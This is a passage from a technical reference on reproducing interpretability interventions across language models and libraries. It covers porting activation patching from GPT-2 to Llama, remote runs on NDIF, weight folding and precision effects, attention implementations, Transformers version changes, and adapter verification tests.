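| Number of blocks | 48, from `config.n_layer` and a default argument | 32, from `config.num_hidden_layers` |
| Restoration window | 10 blocks | About 7, to cover a similar share of the depth |
| Positions to test | 7 | Every token, including the start token |
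| Subject tokens | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 if Llama splits the name in the same way |
| Answer token | 7312 | The index of the same word in Llama's vocabulary |
| Noise | Size not given in the script | A size chosen for Llama's token vectors |

Some of the old values cause errors, while others produce a plausible but wrong map. Llama's configuration has no `n_layer`, so the script stops immediately. If the researcher fixes only this, the old default of 48 blocks causes a second error at block 28, where the ten-block window extends past the end of the model.

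The token values are more dangerous because Llama also has a token with index 7312, and the script would record its probability without warning. If Llama splits the prompt as GPT-2 does, the old positions would add noise to the start token and leave the last piece of " Needle" unchanged. The loop would also skip the final token, " downtown".

The start token provides a simple test of the new positions. In a causal language model, its activations cannot depend on noise added to later tokens, so restoring them should leave the result unchanged at every block. If the start token's row of the map shows any effect, the positions are probably wrong.

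The noise needs a new size because token vectors can have very different lengths in the two models. Noise that hides the subject in GPT2-XL might barely affect Llama or might disrupt its whole calculation. The script doesn't set the noise size or a random seed, so both depend on the installed version of pyvene.

In Llama's gated MLP, the better match for `mlp_activation` is the vector after the multiplication, because restoring only one of the two projections leaves the other noisy. The script also loads GPT-2 without an output layer and calculates probabilities with a pyvene helper. GPT-2 uses its token-embedding matrix for this step, but Llama 3.1 8B has a separate output matrix, so it is safer to load the full Llama model and use its logits.

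### Sending code to NDIF

Shared code is of limited use to researchers who can't run the model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needs about 810 GB of memory just to hold its weights in 16-bit precision. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts models of this size and lets researchers change their activations remotely. Access is free with a registered key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*.

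NNsight originally converted an experiment into data before sending it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "intervention graph" for this purpose. According to NDIF, the graph adds the researcher's operations to the model's own calculation and can run locally or on a remote service.

NNsight now works with the code itself. A remote run has these stages:

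1. NNsight extracts the code inside the trace without running it.
2. It compresses the request and sends it to NDIF with the user's key.
3. The request waits in a queue for the chosen model.
4. NDIF runs the code together with its copy of the model.
5. The user receives the values that the code marked with `.save()`.

In version 0.5.16, NNsight began to send functions as source code instead of bytecode, the lower-level form that Python executes. According to an automated review of the change by Fiotto-Kaufman (2026), the reason was compatibility between Python versions. For example, a researcher using Python 3.10 can send an experiment to a server running Python 3.11. The same update let researchers include their own modules in a request, since the server would otherwise not have them.

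The current release, 0.8.4, still uses `remote=True` to send an experiment to NDIF. A session combines several traces in one request, so the Spain and Italy swap can run as follows:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
        italy = model.model.layers[13].output[:, 4, :]
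    with model.trace("The capital of Spain is"):
        model.model.layers[13].output[:, 4, :] = italy
        logits = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()
```

The Italy vector stays on the server, which returns only the final logits. The researcher's computer needs the model's structure but not its weights. Code that works locally may need changes to run remotely. According to NNsight's April 2026 guide, a list created outside the trace stays empty after a remote run, so the code has to create and save the list inside the trace.

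With remote execution, everyone who uses a hosted model at the same time gets the same weights and software. NDIF can update either, so the same request may give a different result a year later. The code for the swap may also need to change. The April guide treats the output of a GPT-2 block as a tuple and selects `output[0]`, while NNsight's project page for version 0.8.4 describes it as a plain tensor. The difference probably comes from the change in Hugging Face's Transformers that affected Llama and Qwen blocks. For a remote run, the correct form depends on the version on NDIF's server.

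NNsight's `compare()` function lists differences between the local and remote environments, including the versions of NNsight, Transformers and PyTorch. Its output is worth saving with the results. The exact model version needs a separate check. According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), its status functions report the revision as "main" when the server returns none. On Hugging Face, "main" is a branch that can receive new files, so it does not identify fixed weights. For studies of a model during training, NDIF also offers checkpoints on demand, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

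Sending a saved pyvene configuration to NDIF would be ideal, but NNsight code is more practical for remote experiments. Stanford NLP's *NDIF Integration* describes how to wrap an NNsight model in pyvene, but lists remote execution as still under construction. Wu's tutorial also shows a pyvene warning that support for interventions on this backend is very limited.

### Vectors, feature dictionaries and circuits

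Researchers also share the materials for an intervention without the full experiment. Wu loads the original honesty vectors from the file `honest_llama2_chat_7B_o_proj_add_activations.bin`. The filename includes the model, the attention layer's output projection and the operation, so renaming the file could lose part of the definition.

A feature dictionary needs the same kind of information. It is a large set of directions that a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations, uses to describe each activation as a combination of a few features. The dictionary is valid only for the model and component whose activations it was trained on. SAELens, a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, therefore stores the model name and a hook name such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. A pyvene user can translate this hook name to `block_input` at layer 8.

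Circuit files list components and the connections between them. A list of attention heads is enough to find those heads in the same model, but testing the circuit also requires the prompts, the metric and the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. If a file omits these, two researchers could test the same heads and get different results.

### A record for the Spain and Italy experiment

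The following record is an illustration written for this reference, not an established format. It combines the fields of a pyvene configuration with the information that pyvene leaves in the script. Angle brackets mark values a researcher would copy from the run.

```yaml
title: Swap the residual stream at the country token

model:
  repository: openai-community/gpt2
  revision: <full commit hash>
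  precision: float32
  weight_processing: none
  attention_code: eager

software:
  python: <version>
  pytorch: <version>
  transformers: <version>
  intervention_library: <name and version>
  hardware: <processor or GPU>

prompts:
  base: "The capital of Spain is"
  source: "The capital of Italy is"
  tokenizer_revision: <full commit hash>
  start_token: false
  padding: none
  base_tokens: ["The", " capital", " of", " Spain", " is"]
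  source_tokens: ["The", " capital", " of", " Italy", " is"]

component:
  description: residual stream after block 5, counting from zero
  equation: "r = x + Attn(N1(x)); y = r + MLP(N2(r)); change y"
  transformerlens: blocks.5.hook_out
  nnterp: layers_output[5]
  pyvene: {layer: 5, component: block_output}

unit_location:
  role: last token of the country name
  base_index: 3
  source_index: 3
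  dimensions: all 768

operation:
  type: overwrite
  value: y at the source location in an unmodified source run

metric:
  quantity: probability of " Rome" after the last token
  answer_token_id: <index in the GPT-2 vocabulary>
  softmax: over the full vocabulary

checks:
  - replace y with itself; the logits should not change
  - swap before block 0; the result should match the source run

results:
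  base_probability: <value>
  source_probability: <value>
  swapped_probability: <value>
  allowed_difference: <value>
```

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researcher would replace the model details, add the start token to both token lists and change both indices to 4. The researcher would choose the block number by searching on separate prompts, which the record should include. The token's role, the operation and the metric stay the same, so a reader can compare the two records to see what changed between the experiments.

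## How weight processing, precision and software versions change results

The record for the Spain and Italy swap has fields for weight processing, precision and attention code. Two copies of GPT-2 can differ in all three and still give almost the same probabilities for every prompt, but their predictions can differ much more once a researcher changes an activation inside them.

Weight processing changes a model's weights to make its internals easier to analyse while keeping its output distribution the same. TransformerLens has four standard steps, each of which relies on an algebraic identity that holds only for some architectures.

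### Folding normalisation weights into the next layer

GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector, rescales the result, multiplies it by learned weights $w$ and adds a learned bias $b$:

$$c = x - \mathrm{mean}(x), \qquad u = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(c^2) + \epsilon}}, \qquad N(x) = u \odot w + b$$

A linear layer with matrix $W$ and bias $d$ then reads $N(x)$. Multiplying out gives

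$$N(x)\,W + d = u\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + (bW + d)$$

The library can therefore store $\mathrm{diag}(w)W$ and $bW + d$ as the new matrix and bias, and reduce the normalisation to $u$. According to *further comments*, a file of derivations from the TransformerLens project, it never makes sense to think of $w$ and $W$ as separate objects.

Suppose the stream is $x = (1, 3)$, the normalisation has scale $w = (2, 1)$ and shift $b = (0, 1)$, and a single output has weights $(3, 1)$ and bias $d = 0$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $u$ is $(-1, 1)$ and $N(x)$ is $(-2, 2)$, so the output is $-4$. Folding changes the output weights to $(6, 1)$ and the bias to 1, and the output is still $-4$. However, a hook after the normalisation now holds $(-1, 1)$ instead of $(-2, 2)$. Setting that vector to zero gives an output of 0 in the raw model and 1 in the folded one.

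TransformerLens also centres the folded weights. The numbers in $u$ always sum to zero, so subtracting the same constant from all the weights of one output doesn't change that output. Here $(6, 1)$ becomes $(2.5, -2.5)$, which still gives $-4$.

Llama's RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and has no bias. Folding $w$ is still valid, but centring the folded weights is not, because the normalised values need not sum to zero. For example, RMSNorm turns $(1, 3)$ into about $(0.45, 1.34)$. The weights $(6, 1)$ then give 4.02, while the centred weights give $-2.24$. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* instructs users to turn off both bias folding and centring when folding an RMSNorm. Gemma 2 needs another adjustment because its code multiplies by one plus the stored weight.

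In OLMo 2, the normalised vector goes straight into the residual stream, so there is no next layer to fold the normalisation weight $w$ into. The loader in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* turns off folding for this model and issues a warning. It also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, although folding would be mathematically valid if the library multiplied $w$ into the router and every expert.

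### Centring the residual stream and the unembedding

Every part of GPT-2 that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean first. Adding the same number $k$ to all 768 entries therefore has no effect on the prediction:

$$N(x + k\mathbf{1}) = N(x)$$

TransformerLens removes the mean from everything the model writes to the residual stream, including the token vectors, the position vectors and the outputs of attention and MLP layers. The stream then has a mean of zero at every position and effectively has 767 dimensions rather than 768. *further comments* doesn't explain why discarding the mean would help a model, and expresses doubt that it does.

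Swapping the whole vector at " Spain" or adding a fixed vector to the stream gives the same probabilities with or without centring, but swapping single dimensions may give different ones. Suppose the base vector has a mean of 0.1 and the source vector a mean of 0.3. If dimension 10 is swapped in the centred model, its new value is 0.3 lower than in the raw model, while the base vector's other 767 values are only 0.1 lower. Relative to the rest of the vector, dimension 10 is therefore 0.2 lower than in the raw model, which can change the next layer's output.

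Trained directions have the same problem, because a direction found in the raw stream can have a component along $\mathbf{1}$, which activations in the centred stream always lack. A feature dictionary should therefore come with a record of the weight processing used for its training activations. Models with RMSNorm cannot have their streams centred, because their computation depends on the mean. In a processed model, the mean of any residual vector shows whether the library has centred the stream.

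Centring the unembedding matrix subtracts the average logit from every logit, and the softmax removes any such constant:

$$\frac{e^{z_i - k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - k}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Centring the unembedding changes individual logits but not probabilities or differences between logits. For example, an intervention that raises every logit by 2 in the raw model leaves the logit of " Rome" unchanged in the centred one. A paper that uses the logit of one token as its metric therefore has to state whether the unembedding was centred.

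Centring the logits changes the output probabilities of models that cap them. Gemma 2 replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between $-30$ and 30. With a vocabulary of two tokens and logits of 20 and 10, the capped values are 17.48 and 9.65, a difference of 7.84. Centring first gives 5 and $-5$, and the capped difference becomes 9.91, which makes the odds in favour of the first token about eight times as high. TransformerLens switches centring off in `HookedTransformer` for any model with such a cap.

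### Value biases and zeroed heads

In GPT-2, each attention head adds a constant bias $b_V$ to its values before mixing them. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ from one position sum to 1, so the bias passes through the mixing unchanged:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W_V + b_V$$

The head then multiplies $z_i$ by its output matrix $W_O$. Its bias therefore adds the same amount, $b_V W_O$, to the layer's output for every prompt. TransformerLens moves this amount into the layer's output bias and sets $b_V$ to zero:

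$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_{\text{heads}} b_V W_O$$

An example with one head and single numbers in place of vectors shows the effect on experiments. The head's mixed value is 0.5 before the bias, the value bias is 0.2, the output weight is 2 and the output bias is 0.1. In the source run, the mixed value is 0.9.

| | Raw weights | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ in the base run | $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ | $0.5$ |
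| Output bias | $0.1$ | $0.1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.5$ |
| Output without an intervention | $0.7 \times 2 + 0.1 = 1.5$ | $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 = 1.5$ |
| Output with $z$ set to zero | $0.1$ | $0.5$ |
| Output with $z$ from the source run | $1.1 \times 2 + 0.1 = 2.3$ | $0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 = 2.3$ |

In both the raw and folded models, setting $z$ to zero removes the information that the head has gathered, but in the raw model it also removes the bias. TransformerLens describes folding as leaving the numerics the same, but this no longer holds when a researcher zeroes or rescales a head.

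The interchange intervention gives 2.3 in both models because the source value contains the same bias as the base value it replaces. The average of $z$ shifts by the same 0.2 as $z$ itself, so replacing $z$ with its average also gives the same result in both models. The earlier experiment on GPT-2's name movers used average outputs, so value-bias folding cannot explain its result.

The agreement depends on saving and patching with the same weights. If a script loads the raw source value, 1.1, from disk and writes it into the folded model, the output is $1.1 \times 2 + 0.5 = 2.7$, with the bias counted twice.

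Folding value biases can also change the result of blocking attention between two tokens. Suppose the head gives " Spain" a weight of 0.3 and a researcher sets that weight to zero after the softmax. The remaining weights sum to 0.7, so the raw model loses 30% of the bias term, or 0.12, while the folded model keeps all of it. Blocking the score before the softmax avoids this, because the remaining weights still sum to 1. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, a learned "sink" takes a share of every softmax, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than 1 even without an intervention, and folding the value biases would change the models' predictions.

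These are the conditions for all four steps:

| Step | GPT-2, Pythia | Llama, Qwen2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold normalisation weights | Valid | Valid without centring | Invalid | Valid without centring |
| Centre what the model writes to the stream | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Centre the unembedding | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Fold value biases | Valid | Valid for Qwen2; Llama has none | None to fold | None to fold |

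TransformerLens also has an option, off by default, that rewrites each head's query, key, value and output matrices while keeping their products the same. This changes what the individual dimensions within a head represent, so it affects the results of swapping single dimensions but not whole heads. The query and key rewrite doesn't work with Llama's rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors between the two matrices.

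### Raw weights by default in TransformerBridge

`HookedTransformer` applies all four steps unless the user turns them off, as the default arguments in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* show. `TransformerBridge` keeps the published weights and processes them only on request:

```python
# Older loader: all four steps by default
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

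# New loader: raw weights
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

# Optional: the older loader's processing
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The TransformerLens migration guide lists this as the biggest behavioural change. If researchers change only the line that loads GPT-2, the Spain and Italy swap still gives the same probability of " Rome", but the logit of " Rome" and the effect of zeroing a head both change. pyvene, NNsight and nnterp also run the published weights, so reimplementing an older TransformerLens experiment in any of them can produce the same discrepancies.

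Direct logit attribution is especially sensitive to the change. This method estimates how much a component contributes to the logit for " Rome" by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding vector for that token. The raw model applies the final normalisation weights separately, before the unembedding, so leaving them out gives the wrong contributions. Researchers can either fold these weights into the unembedding matrix or multiply by them in their own code.

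Compatibility mode processes weights and also splits `hook_z`, the tensor that holds every head's $z$, into separate heads. Without this split, the last axis has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and `z[:, :, 7] = 0` zeroes one of them instead of the 64 that belong to head 7. TransformerLens' pages are inconsistent about whether the older hook names work without compatibility mode, so some users will turn it on just for the names. Passing `no_processing=True` gives them the names without changing the weights.

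The processing overwrites the weights in memory, and only reloading the model restores them. TransformerLens also warns against calling the function twice. This mistake is common in notebooks, where rerunning a cell repeats the call.

Staying with `HookedTransformer` preserves the old results only if the researcher also keeps the old library version. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the developers have suspended its acceptance tests because of a fault in their test system, so changes to its internals now get little testing.

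### Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic

The algebra behind weight processing assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and the rounding error depends on the number format. The 32-bit format float32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, keeps eight. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If a model stores logits of this size in bfloat16, the result from a single prompt cannot show a change as small as the 0.036 in the name-mover ablation.

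Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the next number the format can store is 258. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two ones first, the total is 258. The order can change with the processor and even the batch size, so identical weights don't guarantee identical logits.

Folding creates further rounding errors. The product of two bfloat16 weights can need 16 significant bits, but the folded matrix keeps only eight. For this reason, TransformerLens recommends loading models without processing when the precision is below 32 bits. It also recommends higher precision for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a tiny change in a router's scores can select a different expert, which may change the layer's output by much more than a rounding error.

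Model families can also round at different points in the same formula. In Modular's *rms_norm*, the Llama version converts the normalised vector to the output format before multiplying by the weights, while the Gemma version multiplies first. One shared RMSNorm function would therefore be slightly wrong for one of the two families in 16-bit arithmetic. A single model's logits can also depend on a software setting. For Llama 2, Hugging Face describes one, `pretraining_tp`, that slows the linear layers but brings the logits closer to the original model's.

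All runs in an experiment should use the same precision, because a base run in float32 and a swapped run in bfloat16 differ by rounding as well as by the swap. If a large model fits into memory only in bfloat16, the researcher can repeat the experiment on a smaller model in both formats to measure how much the effect depends on rounding.

### Eager, sdpa and flash attention

The Transformers library has several implementations of the same attention formula. The eager implementation calculates a weight for every pair of tokens, stores the full table of weights, and then uses it to combine the value vectors. For an 8,192-token text in Llama 3.1 8B, the tables for one layer's 32 heads take about 4.3 GB in 16-bit precision.

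Flash attention avoids storing the table. For each query, it goes through the keys in blocks and keeps the largest score so far, $m$, a running total $\ell$ and a running sum of values $o$. For one new key with score $s$ and value $v$, the update is

$$m' = \max(m, s), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + e^{s-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + e^{s-m'}v$$

After the program processes the last key, $o/\ell$ is the head's mixed value. Each token's weight depends on the final $\ell$, but by the time $\ell$ is final, the program has discarded the scores. A hook therefore has no table of attention weights to read or replace, so experiments on attention patterns usually need eager attention.

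The third option, sdpa, calls PyTorch's function for scaled dot-product attention. This function can use flash attention or another method, depending on the hardware, the number format and the mask. The same setting may therefore run different code on two machines. Transformers normally chooses sdpa if the model supports it, so users have to request eager attention when they load the model:

```python
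model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    dtype=torch.float32,              # torch_dtype in older versions
    attn_implementation="eager")
```

Swapping the residual stream doesn't require eager attention, but in a study that also examines attention patterns, it is simplest to use eager attention for both. Otherwise, a small disagreement between the two parts could come from the difference in attention implementations.

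Padding can produce larger differences. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user left-pads a short text to twelve tokens and gets different final vectors after upgrading Transformers. The user reports that only the masked positions differ, so the predictions for the real tokens are unaffected. A likely cause is that padding at the start has no real token to attend to, and implementations may handle this case differently. If an ablation takes its replacement values from an average over all positions, that average would include the padding, so the values could change with the upgrade.

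### Tuples and tensors in Transformers 4.54

The Transformers release that changed the output of Llama and Qwen blocks from tuples to tensors also cut the code for the standard Llama models to about 500 lines, according to *pypi transformers 4.54.0*.

Suppose a researcher runs four six-token prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and edits a block's output in a PyTorch hook. The residual stream is a 4 × 6 × 4,096 tensor. `output[0]` is the whole tensor in Hugging Face Transformers versions before 4.54, but only the first prompt's slice from 4.54 onward.

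| Code in the hook | Block returns a tuple | Block returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] += v` | Adds `v` at every position of all four prompts | Adds `v` at every position of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, 4, :] = h` | Replaces the vector at position 4 in all four prompts | Stops with an error |

The second form is safer because it names all the axes and fails visibly. The first form works with both versions when the batch contains one prompt, so a quick test on a single sentence won't reveal the problem. With 32 prompts, only one receives the vector, and the average effect falls to about a thirty-second of its true size. The researcher could easily conclude that the vector has almost no influence on Llama.

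A hook can support both formats by finding the tensor first:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    assert h.ndim == 3                # prompt, position, dimension
    h += v
```

Code that supplies its own Llama block has the opposite problem, since it may return a tuple where the new version expects a tensor. An Nvidia example stopped working for this reason (sbhavani, 2026, *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*). The title places the break at version 4.57, three releases later than Dumas does. The difference matters little to someone who has recorded the exact version, but a note such as "a recent version of Transformers" would leave both possibilities open.

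### Versions and settings to record

The earlier record had a single line for weight processing, which is enough for raw weights. For a processed model, it should list the steps separately. It also needs the batch size, which can affect rounding. For an ablation of GPT-2's heads, the new entries could be:

```yaml
weight_processing:
  fold_ln: true
  center_writing_weights: true
  center_unembed: true
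  fold_value_biases: false
batch_size: 32
```

With `fold_value_biases` off, zeroing a head removes the same quantity as in the raw model, so the result is easier to compare with one from pyvene or nnterp. Researchers should write the settings into the loading code as well as the record, because a default can change, as it did between TransformerLens' two loaders. They should also load the exact software and weight versions listed in the record. A file of saved activations needs the same record as the run that produced it.

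Pinning software versions eventually limits transfer experiments, because old versions can't load new model families. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists support for Mistral Large 4 as new in version 5.22.0 of Transformers. A researcher who wants to add this model to a study that used version 4.53 has to upgrade, and the upgrade includes the change to Llama's blocks. Researchers usually check new code by repeating the original experiment on the original model, which also shows whether the upgrade has changed the result.

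## Tests that a model has been connected correctly

Developers can test new code by repeating the original experiment and comparing the results. A newly added model family has no known result to compare against, so they have to test the connection between the library and the model directly. They usually start with a parity test, which runs the same text through the library and through Hugging Face's code and compares the logits. If the logits agree, the library's predictions are correct, but a hook called `attn.hook_out` could still hold something other than the attention output.

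### TransformerLens' four verification phases

TransformerLens' verification program runs four phases by default. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes what each phase compares, and TransformerLens' guide for contributors gives the pass marks:

| Phase | Comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward pass | `TransformerBridge` with raw weights against Hugging Face | 100% |
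| 2. Hooks and gradients | `TransformerBridge` against `HookedTransformer`, both with raw weights | 75% |
| 3. Weight processing | The same two loaders, both with processed weights | 75% |
| 4. Text generation | GPT-2 Medium scores how readable the model's text is | 50%, but a lower score only adds a note |

Models that take images or sound go through further phases. In phases 2 and 3, the only required tests are the comparisons of logits and loss, so a model can pass even if some of its hook tests fail.

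A tiny version of GLM-4.7-Flash scored 100, 100, 85 and 69.3 in the four phases, according to the copy of the project's change history on GitCode, and its logits matched Hugging Face's exactly. The word "random" in the test model's name suggests that its weights are untrained. If so, its text should be gibberish, and its readability score of 69.3 means that phase 4 is a weak test. According to the contributor guide, the phase is lenient, and a low score on a small test model can point to a bug that the other phases miss.

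The full GLM-4.7-Flash, with more than 30 billion parameters, was still unverified because it needs larger hardware. According to TransformerLens, each of the first three phases holds two copies of the model in memory, which for 30 billion parameters comes to about 240 GB in 32-bit precision. Users can drop the Hugging Face copy to save memory, but then phase 1 can't compare the model against it. *TransformerBridge Models*, TransformerLens' public list of results, gives each model's status, text quality and verification date, but not its scores for phases 1 to 3. Researchers who depend on particular hooks should therefore run the phases themselves and read the individual results.

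### Finding the first layer that disagrees

If the logits differ, TransformerLens recommends searching for the first place where the two models disagree:

1. Load both models in float32 with eager attention and without dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training. Leave the weights unprocessed.
2. Run a single token, then five to ten tokens, then a longer text.
3. Compare the token vectors, then the residual stream after each block.
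4. Inside the first block that differs, compare the queries, keys and values, the attention output and the MLP output.

Hugging Face's `hidden_states` list covers the third step:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    _, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)
    ref = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states

for i in range(n_blocks - 1):     # the last entry may be normalised
    diff = (cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_out"] - ref[i + 1]).abs().max()
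    print(i, diff.item())
```

For the fourth step, developers have to attach their own hooks to Hugging Face's modules, because the list contains only the stream between blocks.

Testing texts of different lengths also helps locate errors. With one token, an ordinary attention head gives that token a weight of 1, whatever its query and key are. Mistakes in position encoding or attention scores therefore can't affect the output until there are at least two tokens. According to TransformerLens, most adapter bugs appear with one token, but its short example script for comparing logits uses only the start token, so a model with the wrong position encoding would pass. Errors in a sliding window, which limits how far back a layer can attend, appear only in texts longer than the window.

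TransformerLens lists the usual causes in order of frequency. These are the main ones:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Logits are wrong everywhere, but queries, keys and values are close | Wrong base or scaling in the rotary position encoding |
| Queries, keys and values match, but the attention output doesn't | Wrong number of key heads, or heads split in the wrong places |
| Token vectors and the first block's output are wrong | Missing multiplication of the token vectors, as in Gemma |
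| The residual stream is off by a constant factor | Missing "one plus" in the normalisation weights |
| Logits are flat or extreme | Missing cap on the logits |
| Each head attends to a single token | Missing cap on the attention scores |
| Normalised vectors are off by a tiny amount | Wrong $\epsilon$, often because its name differs between models |
| The first MLP is wrong, but its gate matches | A gated MLP connected as an ordinary one |

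Many of these mistakes come from Hugging Face settings that the adapter did not copy into TransformerLens' configuration. A thin wrapper such as nnterp is less prone to such mistakes because the original code does the whole calculation.

If the raw weights match and the processed ones don't, the fault is in the weight processing. The developer can turn on the four processing steps one at a time until the difference appears. Two optional phases, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing* module, automate this by testing the steps singly and in combination. One cause is a multiplication that Hugging Face performs during the forward pass. Cohere's models, for example, multiply their logits by a constant. Weight processing works on the stored matrices, so the adapter has to multiply the unembedding matrix by the same constant before processing.

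### Rounding error or a bug

Two correct implementations can still give slightly different logits. TransformerLens' working limits for the largest difference come from experience with its own code:

| Precision and attention code | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|
| float32, eager | Under $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and suspicious from $10^{-4}$ |
| float32, sdpa | Under $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| bfloat16, eager | Under $10^{-2}$ |

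Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.016 apart, so any two different logits stored in this range differ by more than the bfloat16 limit. A difference above the limit is therefore a reason to repeat the comparison in float32 before looking for a bug.

A small difference can also be a real error. Suppose a model's normalisation should use $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, but the adapter uses $10^{-5}$. For a vector whose squared entries average 1, the normalised values change by a factor of

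$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 10^{-6}}{1 + 10^{-5}}} \approx 1 - 4.5 \times 10^{-6}$$

An entry near 1 is then wrong by about $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, well within the normal range for rounding error. The error would be about a hundred times larger for a vector whose squared entries average 0.01.

To separate the two, TransformerLens recommends repeating the comparison in float64 on both sides. This format keeps 53 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in float32, so each rounding error is smaller by a factor of about

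$$2^{53-24} = 2^{29} \approx 5 \times 10^{8}$$

Rerunning the comparison in float64 instead of float32 should reduce a difference of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to roughly $4 \times 10^{-13}$ if it comes from rounding. If the wrong $\epsilon$ causes the difference, it stays at about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, because the two computations still use different values of $\epsilon$.

The test works best when every step uses float64. Hugging Face's Llama code converts vectors to float32 inside each normalisation, even when the rest of the model uses float64, so rounding differences may shrink by less than the formula predicts. If the differences shrink only partly, a developer should check for such a conversion before drawing conclusions.

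Mixture-of-experts models need wider error tolerances in low precision because rounding can change which experts their routers choose. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of around $2 \times 10^{-3}$ for the absolute error of the logits. Comparing the chosen experts as well as the logits would show whether a large difference in the logits comes from a different choice of experts.

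### Checks in nnterp and interp-engine

nnterp tests a model every time a user loads it. According to Dumas, it checks that

- module outputs have the expected shapes,
- attention weights sum to 1, if the user has asked for access to them,
- interventions change the model's output, and
- skipping a layer preserves causality, which presumably means that the skip affects only later calculations.

Dumas reports that these checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release, but does not say which check failed. The shape check is the most likely, since taking `output[0]` from a tensor leaves two axes instead of three. Checking at load time is useful because this kind of fault can appear even when the researcher's own script has not changed for months.

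The second check can't apply unchanged to gpt-oss because of its attention sinks, and Dumas lists access to this model's attention weights as unfinished.

Users can run the full test suite on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness and may miss misidentified modules. For instance, if a user's `RenameConfig` swapped the names of the attention layer and the MLP, the shapes would still be right and interventions would still change the output.

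interp-engine's tests compare whole libraries. Lin compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability libraries, and plans to repeat the comparison periodically. Lin writes that this work uncovered several incorrect outputs in other libraries and helped to correct them. However, the announcement doesn't name the libraries or the affected models, or give the size of the errors. Without these details, researchers can't tell whether any published experiment used a faulty version.

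TransformerLens' public records include bugs of this kind, though nothing connects them to Lin's comparison. A user reported that Llama 3.3 70B Instruct does not work, in a report labelled "implementation-inaccuracy" (report 844 in Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, an index of software bug reports). According to TransformerLens' release notes, the same user contributed a compatibility fix for Llama 3.3 70B in version 2.15.0. Version 2.15.1 then corrected Llama's rotary position encoding, the most common cause in the table of symptoms. Both fixes predate `TransformerBridge`, so they concern the library's own reimplementation of Llama.

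Another bug appears only when several prompts run together. louislichen reports in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel* that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave different results for a batch of prompts than for the same prompts one at a time. A proposed TransformerLens fix worked for left padding in the ordinary model, but the difference returned with `ReplacementModel`, a class that replaces MLPs with transcoders (networks trained to imitate an MLP with sparse features). A parity test on one sentence can't detect this, so anyone who runs batches should also compare a padded prompt with the same prompt run alone.

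### Finding mislabelled hooks

A wrapper's logits match Hugging Face's even if its hooks have the wrong names, because each hook passes its tensor on unchanged during an ordinary run. Shape tests can also miss wrong names. In GPT-2 small, for example, the block input, attention output, MLP output and block output all have 768 numbers per token.

The `transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_structure` module in TransformerLens tests whether hooks exist, run and have compatible shapes, without comparing their values. Other TransformerLens tests compare hook values against a `HookedTransformer` reference. The test of the most commonly used hooks has a tolerance of 0.02. The test of all hooks has a default tolerance of 0.5, which the documentation describes as the fraction of mismatches allowed. If that description is accurate, the test would pass a model in which half of the hooks hold the wrong values.

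TransformerLens also skips the comparisons with `HookedTransformer` for architectures whose hooks have different shapes, which are often the ones where a hook name is most likely to mean something else. The value tests will need another reference once the developers remove `HookedTransformer`.

A researcher can use the model's own equations instead. In a pre-norm block, the block input, attention output and MLP output must add up to the block output:

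$$x + a + m = y$$

The equation holds for both sequential blocks, as in GPT-2 and Llama, and parallel blocks, as in Pythia. With nnterp, the test for block 5 is:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of Spain is"):
    x = model.layers_input[5].save()
    a = model.attentions_output[5].save()
    m = model.mlps_output[5].save()
    y = model.layers_output[5].save()

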